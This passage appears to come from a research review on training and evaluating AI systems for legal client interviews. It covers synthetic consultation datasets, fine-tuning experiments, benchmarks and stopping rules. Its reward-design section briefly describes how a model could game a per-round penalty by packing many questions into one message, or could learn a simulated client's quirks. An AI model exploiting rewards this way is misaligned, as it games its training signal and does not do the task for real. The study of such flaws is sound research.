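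GPT-5.2 has the second-highest Inquiry score of the 26 models in DLawBench, yet it often asked excessive questions in LHAW's long working tasks. It may not do this with legal clients, but DLawBench would not detect excessive questioning. Training a model to raise its Inquiry score could therefore produce one that exhausts clients with questions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future tests should score each question separately, for example on whether it is legally targeted and responds to what the client has already said. LeCoDe's evaluation already records which facts came out in which round, so researchers could use a simpler measure now by counting the rounds that produced no new facts. Some of those rounds would contain reasonable questions that the client couldn't answer, and an expert would need to review a sample to see how many.

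Another option is to penalize the model for each question, as in the value-of-information calculations. At the invented loss of 5 per question used earlier, Qwen-max's last five questions would add a loss of 25. They raised its recall from 31.2% to 39.8%, or about 0.8 of a fact, so they were worth asking only if the facts they uncovered were worth at least about 32 each. The tenant's move-in date could easily be worth that much, but recall counts it the same as her two unanswered calls to the landlord, which would be worth less.

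## What synthetic consultation dialogues contain

A model that keeps asking questions until it reaches the limit, or says goodbye after one answer, may have learned to do so from its training conversations. If those conversations are synthetic, their greetings, questions and endings depend on the instructions a developer gave to another model. Counselling researchers have examined such dialogues closely because, like legal researchers, they have few real transcripts to share. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from counselling, and some of it may not apply to law.

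### How models write a consultation

The simplest method is to have one model write the whole conversation in a single pass. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o wrote CACTUS, a set of 31,577 counselling sessions, this way. GPT-4o received a client's intake form and a treatment plan, then wrote both the client's and the counsellor's lines. Sessions were kept only if they ran 20 to 35 turns and scored well enough for quality. Because the model has the whole story from the start, it can have the counsellor ask exactly the question whose answer comes next. A scripted lawyer could likewise ask the tenant for her move-in date without having to search for the relevant facts, as a real lawyer must.

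Alternatively, two models can play the client and the counsellor, each with its own instructions. In SimPsyDial, a set of 1,000 such sessions, the client always opens with "Hello" and the counsellor must ask one question at a time. A session ends after 50 turns, or earlier if the counsellor uses a phrase from a list of farewells.

A developer can also control each stage of a dialogue. In *CATCH*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the opening, middle and end of each counselling session separately. The prompts fix the number of turns in the first two stages. The opening includes a greeting, the middle must not hint at a goodbye, and the end is one long reply that sums up, sets homework and encourages the client. Experts compared dialogues for 60 cases and found that those written in stages followed the therapy better than those written all at once.

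*Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation* (Lan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system for psychiatric interviews that adds a supervisor to the two role-playing models. The supervisor lists the symptoms still unknown, suggests what to ask next and decides when to move to the final stage. A legal version could list key facts instead of symptoms.

For general chat, *TurnWise* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that writes two to eight user messages independently and combines them into one conversation. The method is poorly suited to consultations because a message written independently can't answer a question the adviser has just asked.

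### Questions and suggestions in counselling

Gong and colleagues used ten sets of conversations to test whether Yuan and colleagues' complaint that synthetic data are unrealistic applies to counselling. One set is fully human, two are partly human and seven are synthetic, including three that the team generated in the style of a crisis text line. A language model labelled each counsellor turn as one of eight types, such as question, suggestion or affirmation.

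The human set, ESConv, contains 1,300 chats in which trained crowdworkers support people with a personal problem, which is peer support rather than professional or crisis counselling. The two partly human sets better represent professional counselling because their counsellors' turns come from people following professional norms.

| Conversations | Who wrote the counsellor's turns | Questions | Suggestions |
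|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Peer supporters | 23.8% | 14.5% |
| AnnoMI | People in demonstration sessions | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, with edits by a model | 25.0% | 8.6% |
| PsychEval | One model writing both sides | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| CACTUS | One model writing both sides | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| SimPsyDial | Two models in conversation | 17.6% | 49.0% |
| PsyChain | A chain of several models | 7.4% | 47.4% |
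| Gong and colleagues' own | One model writing both sides | 14.1–17.3% | 17.8–17.9% |
| Gong and colleagues' own | Two models in conversation | 4.7–8.8% | 33.4–38.2% |

The human counsellors asked questions in about a fifth to a quarter of their turns. The rate for synthetic counsellors ranges from far below that to nearly double it, so they show no general tendency to ask too little or too much. Part of this variation is due to the prompts. PsychEval's prompt, for example, calls for frequent Socratic questions.

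Suggestions differ more consistently, making up a larger share of every synthetic set than of any set with human counsellors. If synthetic legal dialogues have the same bias, they would include advice more often than lawyers give it, and a model trained on them might answer too early. But the table doesn't show when the suggestions came, and suggesting that a client keep a diary is much less risky than telling a tenant that her notice is invalid.

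The question shares may also be too low, because a turn that comforts the client and then asks a question gets only one label. In a sample session from Chen and colleagues, the counsellor usually reflects the client's feelings first, but 23 of the 28 turns end in a question. This is another reason to count requests for facts rather than turns when auditing legal data.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much the counsellor's strategy helps to predict the client's next level of distress, allowing for the current level and the stage of the conversation. The human chats scored 0.039, where zero means no help, while the three sets generated by two models in conversation scored between 0.003 and 0.016. CACTUS matched the human score, but probably because one model wrote both sides to a plan. A model can't learn which responses work from a client who says much the same whatever the counsellor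 does. The problem may be smaller in law, where a question such as "When did you move in?" calls for a particular answer.

Telling GPT-4o to vary the counsellor's strategies made the mix only slightly more even, raising the score from 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.89 in the human chats. Three other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 0.71 to 0.73 with the same instruction. A developer who tells a model to "ask questions as a lawyer would" should therefore check the result.

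Synthetic clients can also get the facts wrong. In one of Lan and colleagues' cases, the original patient had occasional urges to self-harm, which friends had stopped in time. The simulated patient said this happened about once a month. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, correctly identified the patients' depression and suicide risk in 27.0% of test cases from the original dialogues and 14.2% from the simulated ones. A legal transcript with the same flaw would pair advice with facts that don't support it.

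### Sessions that stop too soon or run on

Models that generate dialogues have trouble ending them. Gong and colleagues found that a single model often stopped well short of the requested length or ran far past it. They then used a prompt that required 60 to 80 messages, forbade a conclusion before message 60 and included a reminder at message 30 that the conversation was only halfway through. This improved the lengths, but the quota then determined how long a session lasted, regardless of what the client needed. When two models talked to each other, they often continued despite explicit length instructions until the program cut them off.

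Clinicians noticed similar faults in finished sessions. For *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) generated 760 counselling sessions from structured summaries of real therapy. Four clinicians compared 100 of them with sessions from three other synthetic sets and ranked the *Graph2Counsel* sessions best on average. In a later survey, the clinicians reported that even these top-ranked sessions sometimes ended abruptly or dragged on. They also found the turns too even in length and the sequence of check-in, problem, intervention and homework predictable. The clinicians are co-authors of the study, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its data, but the survey results don't show how many sessions had them.

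### Uniform patterns in legal dialogues

Two legal datasets, built to test systems rather than train them, have very regular dialogue formats. One, *LexRAG* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,013 Chinese consultations of exactly five rounds each. Legal experts wrote them, using model-generated questions only as inspiration, so a fixed format can make human-written dialogues uniform too.

In each round, the client asks a question and the expert answers it. In one dialogue, the client reports that the police have frozen a bank card, and the expert's first reply cites the legal article that allows the freeze and recommends collecting evidence. A model trained on these conversations would learn to give advice in its first turn.

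*From Answers to Guidance* (2025) presents 204 dialogues about European Union matters, based on answers that the European Parliament's research service gave to citizens. The dialogues average 4.3 turns and range from 2 to 18. Every system turn answers the citizen and then asks a question that introduces the next part of the legal material. These questions guide the reader through a text and don't gather facts about a case, so counting question marks would greatly overstate how much fact-gathering the system does.

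### How the format could cause each failure

Gong and colleagues did not train a model. Chen, Mandal and their colleagues did, but they did not vary any of the six features below on its own. Each feature could plausibly affect how well a fine-tuned model gathers facts, but these studies do not prove that any of them does, even where they show that the feature exists.

An opening greeting in every dialogue shouldn't by itself make a model repeat greetings, because the training data also contains many later turns without one. Greetings may even be rarer in synthetic data, since the category that includes greetings and small talk covers 20% of supporter turns in ESConv and at most 6.1% in the synthetic counselling sets. *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (2025) reports that the chat model Baichuan2 repeated greetings before any consultation training,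 so such training isn't necessary for the fault. But a stray greeting in a later turn could lead to more, because models that generate dialogues tend to copy the form of earlier exchanges, as Lan and colleagues observed. A developer can check for this by counting greetings by position, since nearly all should be in the adviser's first turn.

The risk is greater when developers cut transcripts into pieces. Suppose they split a five-round consultation into five pairs, each with one client message and one reply. Every client message then looks like the start of a conversation, so the model can't learn to greet clients only at the start and may answer "I moved in three years ago" with "Hello!" Losing earlier turns could also cause premature answers. If the tenant gave her move-in date in round two and the lawyer advised her in round five, the fifth pair shows definite advice without the fact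 that justified it.

Mandal and colleagues trained one counselling model on 28,434 pairs that included only the client's latest message, and two others on the full conversation history. The first model scored almost the same as the better of the two, but all three were trained on different conversations, and the scoring excluded greetings. To find training examples with missing history, one can look for later replies whose input contains no earlier adviser turn, or that rely on facts missing from the input.

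Converting dialogues to the chat template, the fixed format that marks who wrote each message, can mislabel the speakers. A conversion program might assume that speakers alternate, but the prompt Gong and colleagues used lets the client send two messages in a row. The program would then swap every label after the first such pair, and the model would learn to speak as the client, including thanks and goodbyes. In SimPsyDial, swapping the labels from the start would attribute the client's fixed "Hello" to the adviser.

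Correctly formatted dialogues can still confuse the speakers' roles. In the two-model counselling sessions, simulated clients sometimes drifted into the counsellor's role after several turns. Developers should convert a sample of the training examples back into readable text and check who says what. In a set of tenancy consultations, searching the adviser's turns for "my landlord" would find many of the errors.

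Developers also choose which parts of a transcript the model learns to reproduce. If they include the client's turns, the model may ask a tenant when she moved in, write "three years ago" itself and advise her on that basis. The software normally prevents this by stopping the model at the end of its turn, but only if the model produces the marker that ends a turn. Chen and colleagues train only on the counsellor's reasoning and reply, though they don't test the effect of including the client's turns. The client's share of the text varies. In the consultations of Li and colleagues, answers are about eight and a half times as long as questions, so client text, if included, would make up only about a tenth of what the model learned to reproduce. Developers can check that client turns are excluded by calculating their share of the text the model is trained to reproduce, which should be zero.

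If every training consultation contains five questions before the advice, the model can succeed in training by always asking five. It would then ask four unnecessary questions of a tenant with one missing fact and give premature advice to a client with seven. A uniform style of reply could have a similar effect. In the sample session from Chen and colleagues, the client agrees to write a diary for five minutes a day, and the counsellor then asks whether this will require a quiet place. A model that learns to end nearly every turn with a question may keep asking when nothing useful is left to ask. Developers can compare the number of questions before the advice with the number of key facts missing at the start. If consultations with more missing facts don't contain more questions, the data train the model to ask a fixed number.

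Fixed endings could teach a model to stop at the wrong cue. In the reasoning that Chen and colleagues generate for their training data, a session may move to its ending once the client plans to act, has thanked the counsellor and has no remaining concerns. A tenant might write "Thanks, I'll talk to my landlord" after learning only that the landlord needs a court order to evict her. She has no other concerns because she doesn't know her move-in date matters, and a model trained on this pattern might end the session before asking for it.

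A list of farewell phrases, like SimPsyDial's, can also end a generated session too early. If the list included "take care", the program would end a legal consultation at "take care to keep your receipts". Sessions that stop at a turn limit contain no closing for the model to learn from. Developers can check for both problems by reading the last adviser turn in a sample of dialogues to see whether the adviser has answered the client's question by then. They should also count the dialogues that stopped exactly at the limit.

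## Experiments that fine-tune models on consultation dialogues

Researchers have to train a model on consultation dialogues and compare it with the untrained version to find out whether flaws in the dialogues, such as a fixed number of questions or a goodbye at the wrong cue, affect the model. Two teams have done this for legal interviews. Their trained models gathered more information than the untrained ones, but neither team counted any of the four failures.

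### Three training sets from the same consultations

Yuan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model that is now old. All three training sets came from the same 2,956 LeCoDe consultations, and the copies shared one prompt and one set of training settings. The sets differed in how the team turned a consultation into a dialogue:

- For Direct training, the team kept the real conversation, and the model learned to predict each of the lawyer's turns from everything said before it.
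- For Key-fact training, the larger model Qwen-max read each fact on the annotators' list and wrote a question to elicit it. The dialogue then alternates between these questions and the facts that answer them.
- Key-fact-e training works in the same way, except that each question covers one to three facts.

If the tenant's list contained her move-in date, her partner's move-in date and the date of the notice, a Key-fact dialogue would use three questions, while a Key-fact-e dialogue might combine them into one: "When did you and your partner each move in, and when did the notice arrive?"

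The table shows the results on the 740 test consultations. As before, a model judge rated the advice out of 100.

| Training | Listed facts obtained | Obtained in the first five rounds | Average rounds (limit 10) | Advice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 27.7% | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| Direct | 37.2% | 25.6% | 9.6 | 52.4 |
| Key-fact | 53.8% | 43.5% | 9.2 | 59.4 |
| Key-fact-e | 51.0% | 45.3% | 6.6 | 59.5 |

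Key-fact training raised the number of facts the model obtained in an average case from about 2.8 of nine to 4.8. The trained model obtained a larger share of the facts than Qwen2.5-72B (39.6%), which is from the same family and ten times its size, and Qwen-max (39.8%), which wrote the training questions. Writing those questions was easier than interviewing because Qwen-max could see each fact before it wrote the question.

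Training on the real transcripts helped much less. In the first five rounds, the Direct model obtained slightly fewer facts than the untrained one. It also got the important facts later, with its NDCG falling from 70.1% to 62.3%, whereas Key-fact training raised it to 84.7%. This may be because a real consultation runs to about 15 exchanges, and a model that spreads out its questions as the lawyers did will have asked too few halfway through a ten-round test.

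Yuan and colleagues criticise synthetic dialogues for failing to capture how lawyers pursue missing facts, yet their own partly synthetic dialogues beat real ones as training data by 16.6 percentage points. People with legal training picked out the facts for these dialogues from real consultations, using what lawyers asked and clients said, and Qwen-max only turned each fact into a question. The result therefore doesn't show that real consultations are unnecessary. A model that also had to invent the facts might produce much worse training data.

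Some of the gain may also be specific to this test. Qwen-max played the simulated client, and the trained models had learned to phrase their questions as Qwen-max does. The client could give at most three facts per reply, which is also the most that a Key-fact-e question covers. Repeating the test with a different model as the client would show how much of the gain remains.

### Did the trained models learn when to stop?

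The models seem to have picked up the number of questions in their training data. A training case has 9.2 facts on average, so a Key-fact dialogue contains about nine questions if it covers each fact once, and the model trained on these dialogues averaged 9.2 rounds. Key-fact-e dialogues need fewer questions, and that model averaged 6.6. (This is 34% below the untrained model's ten rounds, not 51.5% as in the team's chart.)

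These averages don't show whether the models stopped at the right point in each case. A model that asks every client six or seven questions has about the same average as one that asks three when few facts are missing and ten when many are. Both Key-fact models lacked nearly half of the listed facts when they gave advice, so some of that advice was probably premature.

Training also didn't teach the models which facts matter most. Weighting the facts by importance raises the Key-fact model's recall only from 53.8% to 55.1%, and the Key-fact-e model's from 51.0% to 51.1%. This is unsurprising, because the training dialogues include a question for every listed fact, even those the annotators considered not directly relevant to the case. An easy experiment would be to drop these questions from the training data and check whether the model asks fewer unnecessary questions while still obtaining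 the important facts.

The better advice scores have at least two possible explanations. The trained models knew more about each case, but they may also have learned what good advice looks like, since the annotators' summaries of the lawyers' advice were meant partly for training. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest advice score, 62.2, despite having about half the Key-fact model's recall. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving every model the same finished interview and comparing the advice.

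### Dialogues from a simulated law office

In *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction*, Yue, Huang and colleagues trained models mainly on synthetic dialogues. Their simulator, MASER, uses GPT-4o to play a client, a lawyer and a supervisor. The lawyer must interview the client and then draft a court complaint, so the experiment tests fact-gathering but not advice.

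GPT-4o first extracts the facts, claims, evidence and legal reasoning from 4,532 Chinese civil judgments. The client receives the facts, a personality, a speaking style and one of five levels of legal knowledge. The lawyer receives the court's analysis, the relevant law and a seven-point agenda, which runs from the client's personal details to evidence that might help the other side. The supervisor reads each turn and either approves it or suggests changes, which the speaker then uses to revise it. The interview ends when the lawyer writes "Inquiry ends" or reaches the turn limit.

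The supervisor also makes the client volunteer less. In one dialogue, the client at first gives his name, sex, date of birth, ethnicity and city all at once. After the supervisor steps in, he leaves out his date of birth, and the lawyer has to ask for it. This is sensible because simulated clients tend to disclose too readily, as *CounselTraj* (2026) found in counselling dialogues.

Yue and colleagues trained three small, older chat models on these dialogues and about 4,000 other multi-turn legal consultations. The models learned only the lawyer's turns. The team tested them on 693 cases from later judgments. GPT-4o again played the client and the supervisor, and scored the interviews and most parts of the complaints. The table shows each score out of 100 before and after training.

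| Base model | Interview | Facts and reasons in the complaint | Evidence in the complaint | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 → 79.0 | 37.8 → 54.2 | 34.2 → 54.6 | 6.2 → 8.5 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 62.8 → 80.4 | 35.7 → 48.2 | 31.0 → 31.8 | 4.3 → 8.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 68.4 → 79.3 | 34.2 → 48.0 | 29.4 → 31.7 | 9.9 → 9.2 |

The Baichuan2 interview score before training is for the 7B model itself. The team's before-and-after comparison uses the larger 13B model's score as the baseline, which makes the improvement look slightly smaller.

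All three models wrote better accounts of the facts after training, but only Qwen2.5 got much better at setting out the evidence. Qwen2.5's average over all seven parts of the complaint score rose from 57.8 to 73.7, just above GPT-4o's 71.4. About 45% of that rise came from following the complaint template, where its score rose from 41.5 to 91.7. Following the template helps someone who needs a complaint, but it is little evidence of how well the model interviews.

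Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's interview score by 7.6 points when GPT-4o played the client and supervisor, but by only 4.0 points when Qwen2.5-72B played both roles. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lawyer model shows more of its ability with GPT-4o because GPT-4o is a more responsive client. But GPT-4o also generated the training dialogues, so the trained model may do best with a client that talks like the one in those dialogues.

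Yue and colleagues treat longer interviews as a sign that the model is looking for more detail. In one of their examples, GPT-4o finished in four rounds without asking the client's sex or clarifying a vague mention of a sum of 1,500. The trained Qwen2.5 model took nine rounds and asked about both. However, the untrained models' interviews never exceeded ten rounds, while the trained models' went up to 15. If the trained and untrained models had different round limits, that could explain part of the increase in the average number of rounds.

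A model trained this way might also ask too many questions when a client only wants advice. The first six rounds of the interviews were mostly about personal information. A court complaint needs these details, but the tenant with the 60-day notice shouldn't have to give her ethnicity and date of birth before she learns whether she has to leave.

### The four failures before and after training

No published experiment appears to train a model on synthetic legal dialogues and count premature answers, unnecessary questions, repeated greetings or early endings. The table shows how close the two experiments come to doing this. An empty cell means the team reported nothing about that failure.

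| Experiment | Premature answers | Over-questioning | Repeated greetings | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCoDe, Direct | | | | |
| LeCoDe, Key-fact | | | | |
| LeCoDe, Key-fact-e | | | | |
| MASER, Qwen2.5 | | | | Shortest interview: 1 round → 3 |
| MASER, InternLM2.5 | | | | Shortest interview: 1 round → 3 |
| MASER, Baichuan2 | | | Noted before training, not counted | Shortest interview: 2 rounds → 3 |

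The shortest interview is weak evidence about early termination because it is one conversation out of 693, but it does show that no trained model stopped after one question. Yue and colleagues say Baichuan2 used fewer rounds after training because the untrained model tended to repeat greetings when it should have ended the conversation. This suggests that training reduced the fault, but they don't report how often it occurred before or after.

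MASER's test measures over-questioning indirectly, through the logic part of the interview score. The criteria for logic require the lawyer not to return to topics already discussed. Qwen2.5's logic score rose from 72.7 to 79.2 after training. The score also covers other faults, so the model could have improved on those while repeating itself as often as before.

If both teams kept their test conversations, they could fill in some of the empty cells without retraining any models. For LeCoDe, a judge would check whether each piece of advice depends on a listed fact that the model hadn't obtained and, if so, whether the model disclosed that. The judge could also mark each question the client had already answered.

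### Why legal-specialist models don't settle the matter

There are many more results for legal-specialist models, and these are tempting as evidence about fine-tuning. They point in different directions.

| Legal-specialist model | Test | Result | A general model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalOne-8B | LexPilot | 23.2% premature, 41.0% over-asking | GLM-5.3: 22.0% and 47.0% |
| LawLLM-7B | LexPilot | 67.8% premature, 47.2% over-asking | GLM-5.3: 22.0% and 47.0% |
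| LegalOne-8B | DLawBench | Asked 9.5% of the experts' questions | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct: 12.3% |
| ChatLaw-13B | LeCoDe | 16.7% of facts in 4.4 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B: 31.1% in 10.0 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | LeCoDe | 21.8% of facts in 4.2 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B: 31.1% in 10.0 |
| Tongyi Farui | LeCoDe | 28.4% of facts in 8.9 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B: 31.1% in 10.0 |
| LawLLM-13B | MASER's test | Interview score 55.6 | Baichuan2-13B: 69.4 |

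In LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues found that LegalOne-8B was better than all five open general models at telling complete consultations from underspecified ones, with a macro-F1 of 0.677 against 0.650 for the best of them, GLM-5.3. LegalOne-8B scored higher than GLM-5.3 because it asked fewer needless questions, but it answered slightly more often when facts were missing. It was also worse than four of the five open models at choosing what to ask. When Zhang and colleagues required a question, it asked a useful one within two rounds in 61.7% of cases.

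In DLawBench, LegalOne-8B came last of 26 models. This contradicts its LexPilot result less than it seems to, because the tasks differ. In LexPilot, the model reads a short Chinese consultation and makes a single decision, whereas in DLawBench it must conduct a full interview and write a memo, and many of the cases concern US law. LegalOne-8B also came last more because of its memos than its questions. Its Inquiry score was 9.5%, not far below the next-worst model's 12.3%, but its memos covered only 20.2% of the facts, compared with 48.6%. Its Fidelity score was 26.8%, meaning the consultation supported little of what its memos claimed. A score that low may reflect trouble with the task's format as much as a lack of legal skill.

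Zhang and colleagues, the DLawBench team, conclude that specialising in law doesn't by itself solve the problem of interactive consultation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that training on consultations fails, because LegalOne was trained for a different purpose. *LegalOne* (2026) describes three phases of training. The first adds legal knowledge while limiting how much the model forgets, the second teaches it to reproduce explicit legal reasoning, and the third uses reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. A model could complete all three without practising how to interview a client.

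LawLLM-7B did badly in LexPilot, asking for more facts in 47.2% of the complete consultations but only 32.2% of the underspecified ones. A general tendency to answer or to ask can't easily explain why it asked more often when nothing was missing. Even with the complete consultation, it scored only 0.218 on predicting verdicts, compared with 0.553 for GLM-5.3, so asking questions wouldn't have helped it much.

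In LeCoDe, ChatLaw and Lawyer-LLaMA often gave advice without asking questions first. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following rather than to anything the models had learned about law. In *Ready Jurist One*'s drafting task, by contrast, LawLLM continued to the 20-round limit every time. These models err in opposite directions, which suggests that legal fine-tuning has no single typical effect on when a model stops.

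*UCL-Bench* (Gan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to a before-and-after comparison, because it tests each of its three legal models alongside a general chat model from the same family. It covers 22 kinds of legal task in Chinese, and a model's score is the share of its conversations that a model judge rates above ChatGPT's, with ties counting as half. All the models are now old. DISC-LawLLM, built on a Baichuan 13B model, scored 37.4% overall, while Baichuan2-13B-Chat scored 57.7%. Wisdom-Interrogatory, built on a Baichuan 7B model with 40 gigabytes of legal data, scored 50.9%, against 53.8% for Baichuan2-7B-Chat. Fuzi-Mingcha, built on ChatGLM-6B, scored 34.0%, against 53.2% for the later ChatGLM3-6B.

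Despite these overall scores, the legally trained Wisdom-Interrogatory did better than Baichuan2-7B-Chat on consultations about real cases, scoring 76.5% to 31.3%. The difference is large even for a task with 50 examples. But the simulated user in this test asks the questions, for at most three exchanges, so the result is evidence that legal training can improve answers, not that it improves fact-gathering. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal training, because Baichuan2 is a newer generation than the model Wisdom-Interrogatory started from and has had general chat training.

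Gan and colleagues also found that models with longer conversations tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.68. They think the extra turns mostly came from models failing to resolve the user's problem, while Yue and colleagues see extra turns as a sign of thoroughness. Both may be right about their own test, since the user asks the questions in Gan's test and the model asks them in Yue's.

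To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would have to run each legal model and the model it was fine-tuned from on the same test. LexPilot and DLawBench don't report scores for the model LegalOne-8B was fine-tuned from, and the general models they include are mostly far larger. LeCoDe's training runs allow this comparison, and legal training helped in them. What a model was trained to reproduce therefore seems more important than whether it has had "legal training".

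### Rewarding useful questions

Training a model by imitation gives it no signal about whether a question was worth asking. If the lawyer in a training transcript asks for the landlord's first name, the model becomes more likely to ask for it too, just as it would if the lawyer had asked for the move-in date.

Training by reward can treat the two questions differently. The model writes several possible replies, and a simulator continues the conversation from each one. A program or another model scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. Preference training is a simpler version in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one.

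There is little direct evidence on how reinforcement learning affects a legal interview. Yuan and colleagues leave it to future work. They mention a 2024 project by Wu and colleagues that applied reinforcement learning to legal consultation, but count it among the studies that mainly evaluated the final advice. Chen, Mandal and their colleagues trained their counselling models on example replies, so those experiments don't provide this evidence either. The method in *Let Me Clarify* favours questions that lead to accurate final answers, but it comes from outside law.

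Judging by the results so far, a reward for fact recall alone would favor the Key-fact model, which obtained about a quarter of a fact more per case than the Key-fact-e model, even though it needed 2.6 more rounds. At the invented loss of 5 per round used earlier, those rounds add a loss of 13, so the longer interview is worthwhile only if each additional fact reduces the loss by more than about 51. A per-round penalty would also be flawed, because a model could avoid it by putting eight questions in one message. Penalizing each fact requested would prevent this.

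A reward based only on the model's first reply would fail in a different way, because it would score a model that always asks a question slightly above Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test. With the earlier figures of 19 for a premature answer and 5 for a needless question, Claude Opus 5's expected loss on a pair of LexPilot consultations, one complete and one underspecified, is 0.164 × 19 + 0.387 × 5, or about 5.1. A model that always asks has a loss of exactly 5. The reward has to cover the whole conversation, because over that length a model that never stops asking keeps adding to its loss and never gives advice.

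Rewarding correct verdicts would avoid having to assign a value to each fact. In LexPilot, predictions got worse after off-target questions, so this reward should discourage such questions. The reward would be noisy because lucky guesses would earn it too, but running each conversation several times during training and averaging the results could reduce the noise.

All these rewards depend on a simulated client, and a model that trains against one will learn its quirks. DLawBench warns that a system could learn to do well with the benchmark's simulated client without becoming a competent or safe interviewer. A simulated client that never loses patience is a particular danger because it gives the model no reason to keep the interview short. Developers could have the client leave with some probability after each unnecessary question, and score the conversation as a failure if it does.

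### The comparison that is still missing

Yuan and colleagues kept the base model, prompt, source cases and training settings the same and changed only the dialogues. But their training sets differ in several ways: the Direct and Key-fact sets, for example, differ in who wrote the questions, how many there are, the order of the facts and how much other talk surrounds them. Any of these differences could explain the improvement from Direct to Key-fact training.

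A better experiment would start with one set of synthetic consultations in which the number of questions follows the number of missing facts, and then make versions of it that differ in one feature each:

| Training dialogues | Failures to expect if the feature matters |
|---|---|
| Original synthetic set | None (reference) |
| Always five questions before the advice | Over-questioning when little is missing, premature answers when a lot is |
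| Later replies separated from the earlier conversation | Repeated greetings, premature answers |
| Goodbye as soon as the client says thanks | Early termination |
| Lawyers' real turns from the same cases | Unknown |

Every version should contain the same cases, about as much text and, wherever possible, the same final advice. The endings in the original set need particular care because Gong and colleagues found that models often miss the natural stopping point when they generate dialogues. A lawyer could mark the point in each case where the client has said enough. Researchers should also test the model before fine-tuning, and train on each version at least three times, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

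The test cases should have versions with no key facts missing, one missing and several missing. The model should be free to ask questions, give conditional advice or end the conversation, and should not have to give a verdict at the end. A different model from the one that wrote the training dialogues should play the client, so that the trained models don't benefit from a familiar style. Lawyers should check a sample of the labels for each failure, including those for conditional advice.

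The test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose the untrained model answers prematurely in 20% of underspecified consultations. Researchers would need about 1,100 such consultations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. LexPilot's 432 would be enough to detect a rise to about 28%. These figures apply if the two models' results are independent. Testing both models on the same cases would normally reduce the number required.

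## Prompts and stopping rules used without further training

A developer who can't fine-tune a model can still change its prompt or write a program that controls the conversation. The program can fix repeated greetings by deleting any self-introduction after the first turn. The other three failures are harder to fix this way, since they depend on what information the model has about the case.

### What the wording of a prompt can do

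*When and What to Ask* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to ask for missing key information before offering advice, as an expert would, and to answer directly if nothing is missing. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated legal environment, the lawyer's prompt lets only the client end the consultation, to keep it from ending too early.

These prompts still leave the model to judge what is missing. LexPilot's prompt gave similar instructions, and even the best model in that test made both mistakes. Outside law, *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompt changes on ambiguous general questions. Adding one worked example cut Qwen 3.5 Flash's average from 1.07 turns to 0.95, but its success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.3%. The other change, called the explanation method, raised the success rate only to 71.5%.

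### MAP-Law: stopping when the legal elements have support

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Law*, give part of the decision to a program, which works in a loop:

1. The program loads a list of legal elements for the type of case.
2. It compares the client's facts and any retrieved law with each element, and marks the element as unsupported, partly supported or fully supported.
3. It calculates coverage, the share of elements that count as covered, and the share of retrieved items that match at least one element.
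4. It stops if coverage is at least 85% and the share of matching items at least 70%. It also stops after two rounds in a row that add very little (a gain below 0.05), or after seven rounds.
5. Otherwise, a language model picks an element that lacks support and chooses whether to search for statutes, search for cases, ask the client or conclude. The program records the result and returns to step 2.

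Suppose a worker writes, "My boss sacked me by text after three years. Can I get compensation?" The list has four elements: she was an employee, her employer dismissed her, the dismissal had no lawful ground, and she had worked there for a certain time. Her message covers the dismissal and the length of service, so coverage is 50%. In round 1 the system finds the statute that lists lawful grounds for dismissal, but coverage stays at 50% because the reason her boss gave is still missing. In round 2 the system asks for the reason, and she says there was none, which raises coverage to 75%. In round 3 it asks whether she had an employment contract, and she says she did, so coverage reaches 100% and the loop ends.

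The system could also have stopped one round too early, because the prompt for the language model in step 5 allows it to stop once coverage reaches 70%, below the program's own threshold of 85%. At 75% coverage, the system could have promised her compensation without establishing whether she was an employee or a freelancer.

Cheng and colleagues tested MAP-Law on 50 synthetic Chinese labour-law cases, with the correct list of elements supplied for each.

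| Version | Elements covered | Average rounds | Items retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro chooses the actions | 100% | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Simple fixed rules choose the actions | 78% | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| Fixed rules, without the stopping check in step 4 | 78% | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| Always seven rounds, without the list | 0% | 7.0 | 18.0 |

The 0% in the last row is an unfair measure of fixed limits. Coverage counts only what the program records against the list, and this version has no list, so it would score zero even if it found every relevant statute.

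Removing the stopping check changed nothing, because the fixed rules could still end the search. They covered every element in 39 cases and none in the other 11, which concerned social insurance and non-compete agreements. In those 11, they searched for all seven rounds, and the test for small gains never stopped them. When Cheng and colleagues let another model, Qwen-Plus, choose the actions in these cases, it reached full coverage within two rounds. Forcing it to continue to round seven nearly quadrupled the text it processed and added no coverage. Stopping therefore saved computation, but coverage depended on choosing the right search.

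The reported averages also suggest that the system never asked the clients a question. A statute search returns up to three items. If the last of DeepSeek's 3.36 rounds was the decision to conclude, and the other 2.36 were all searches that returned three items each, the total would be 7.08 items, exactly the reported average. The same calculation gives the reported 11.64 items for the fixed rules. The prompt may explain the lack of questions, since it allows the system to ask the client one only when the query is "too ambiguous to proceed".

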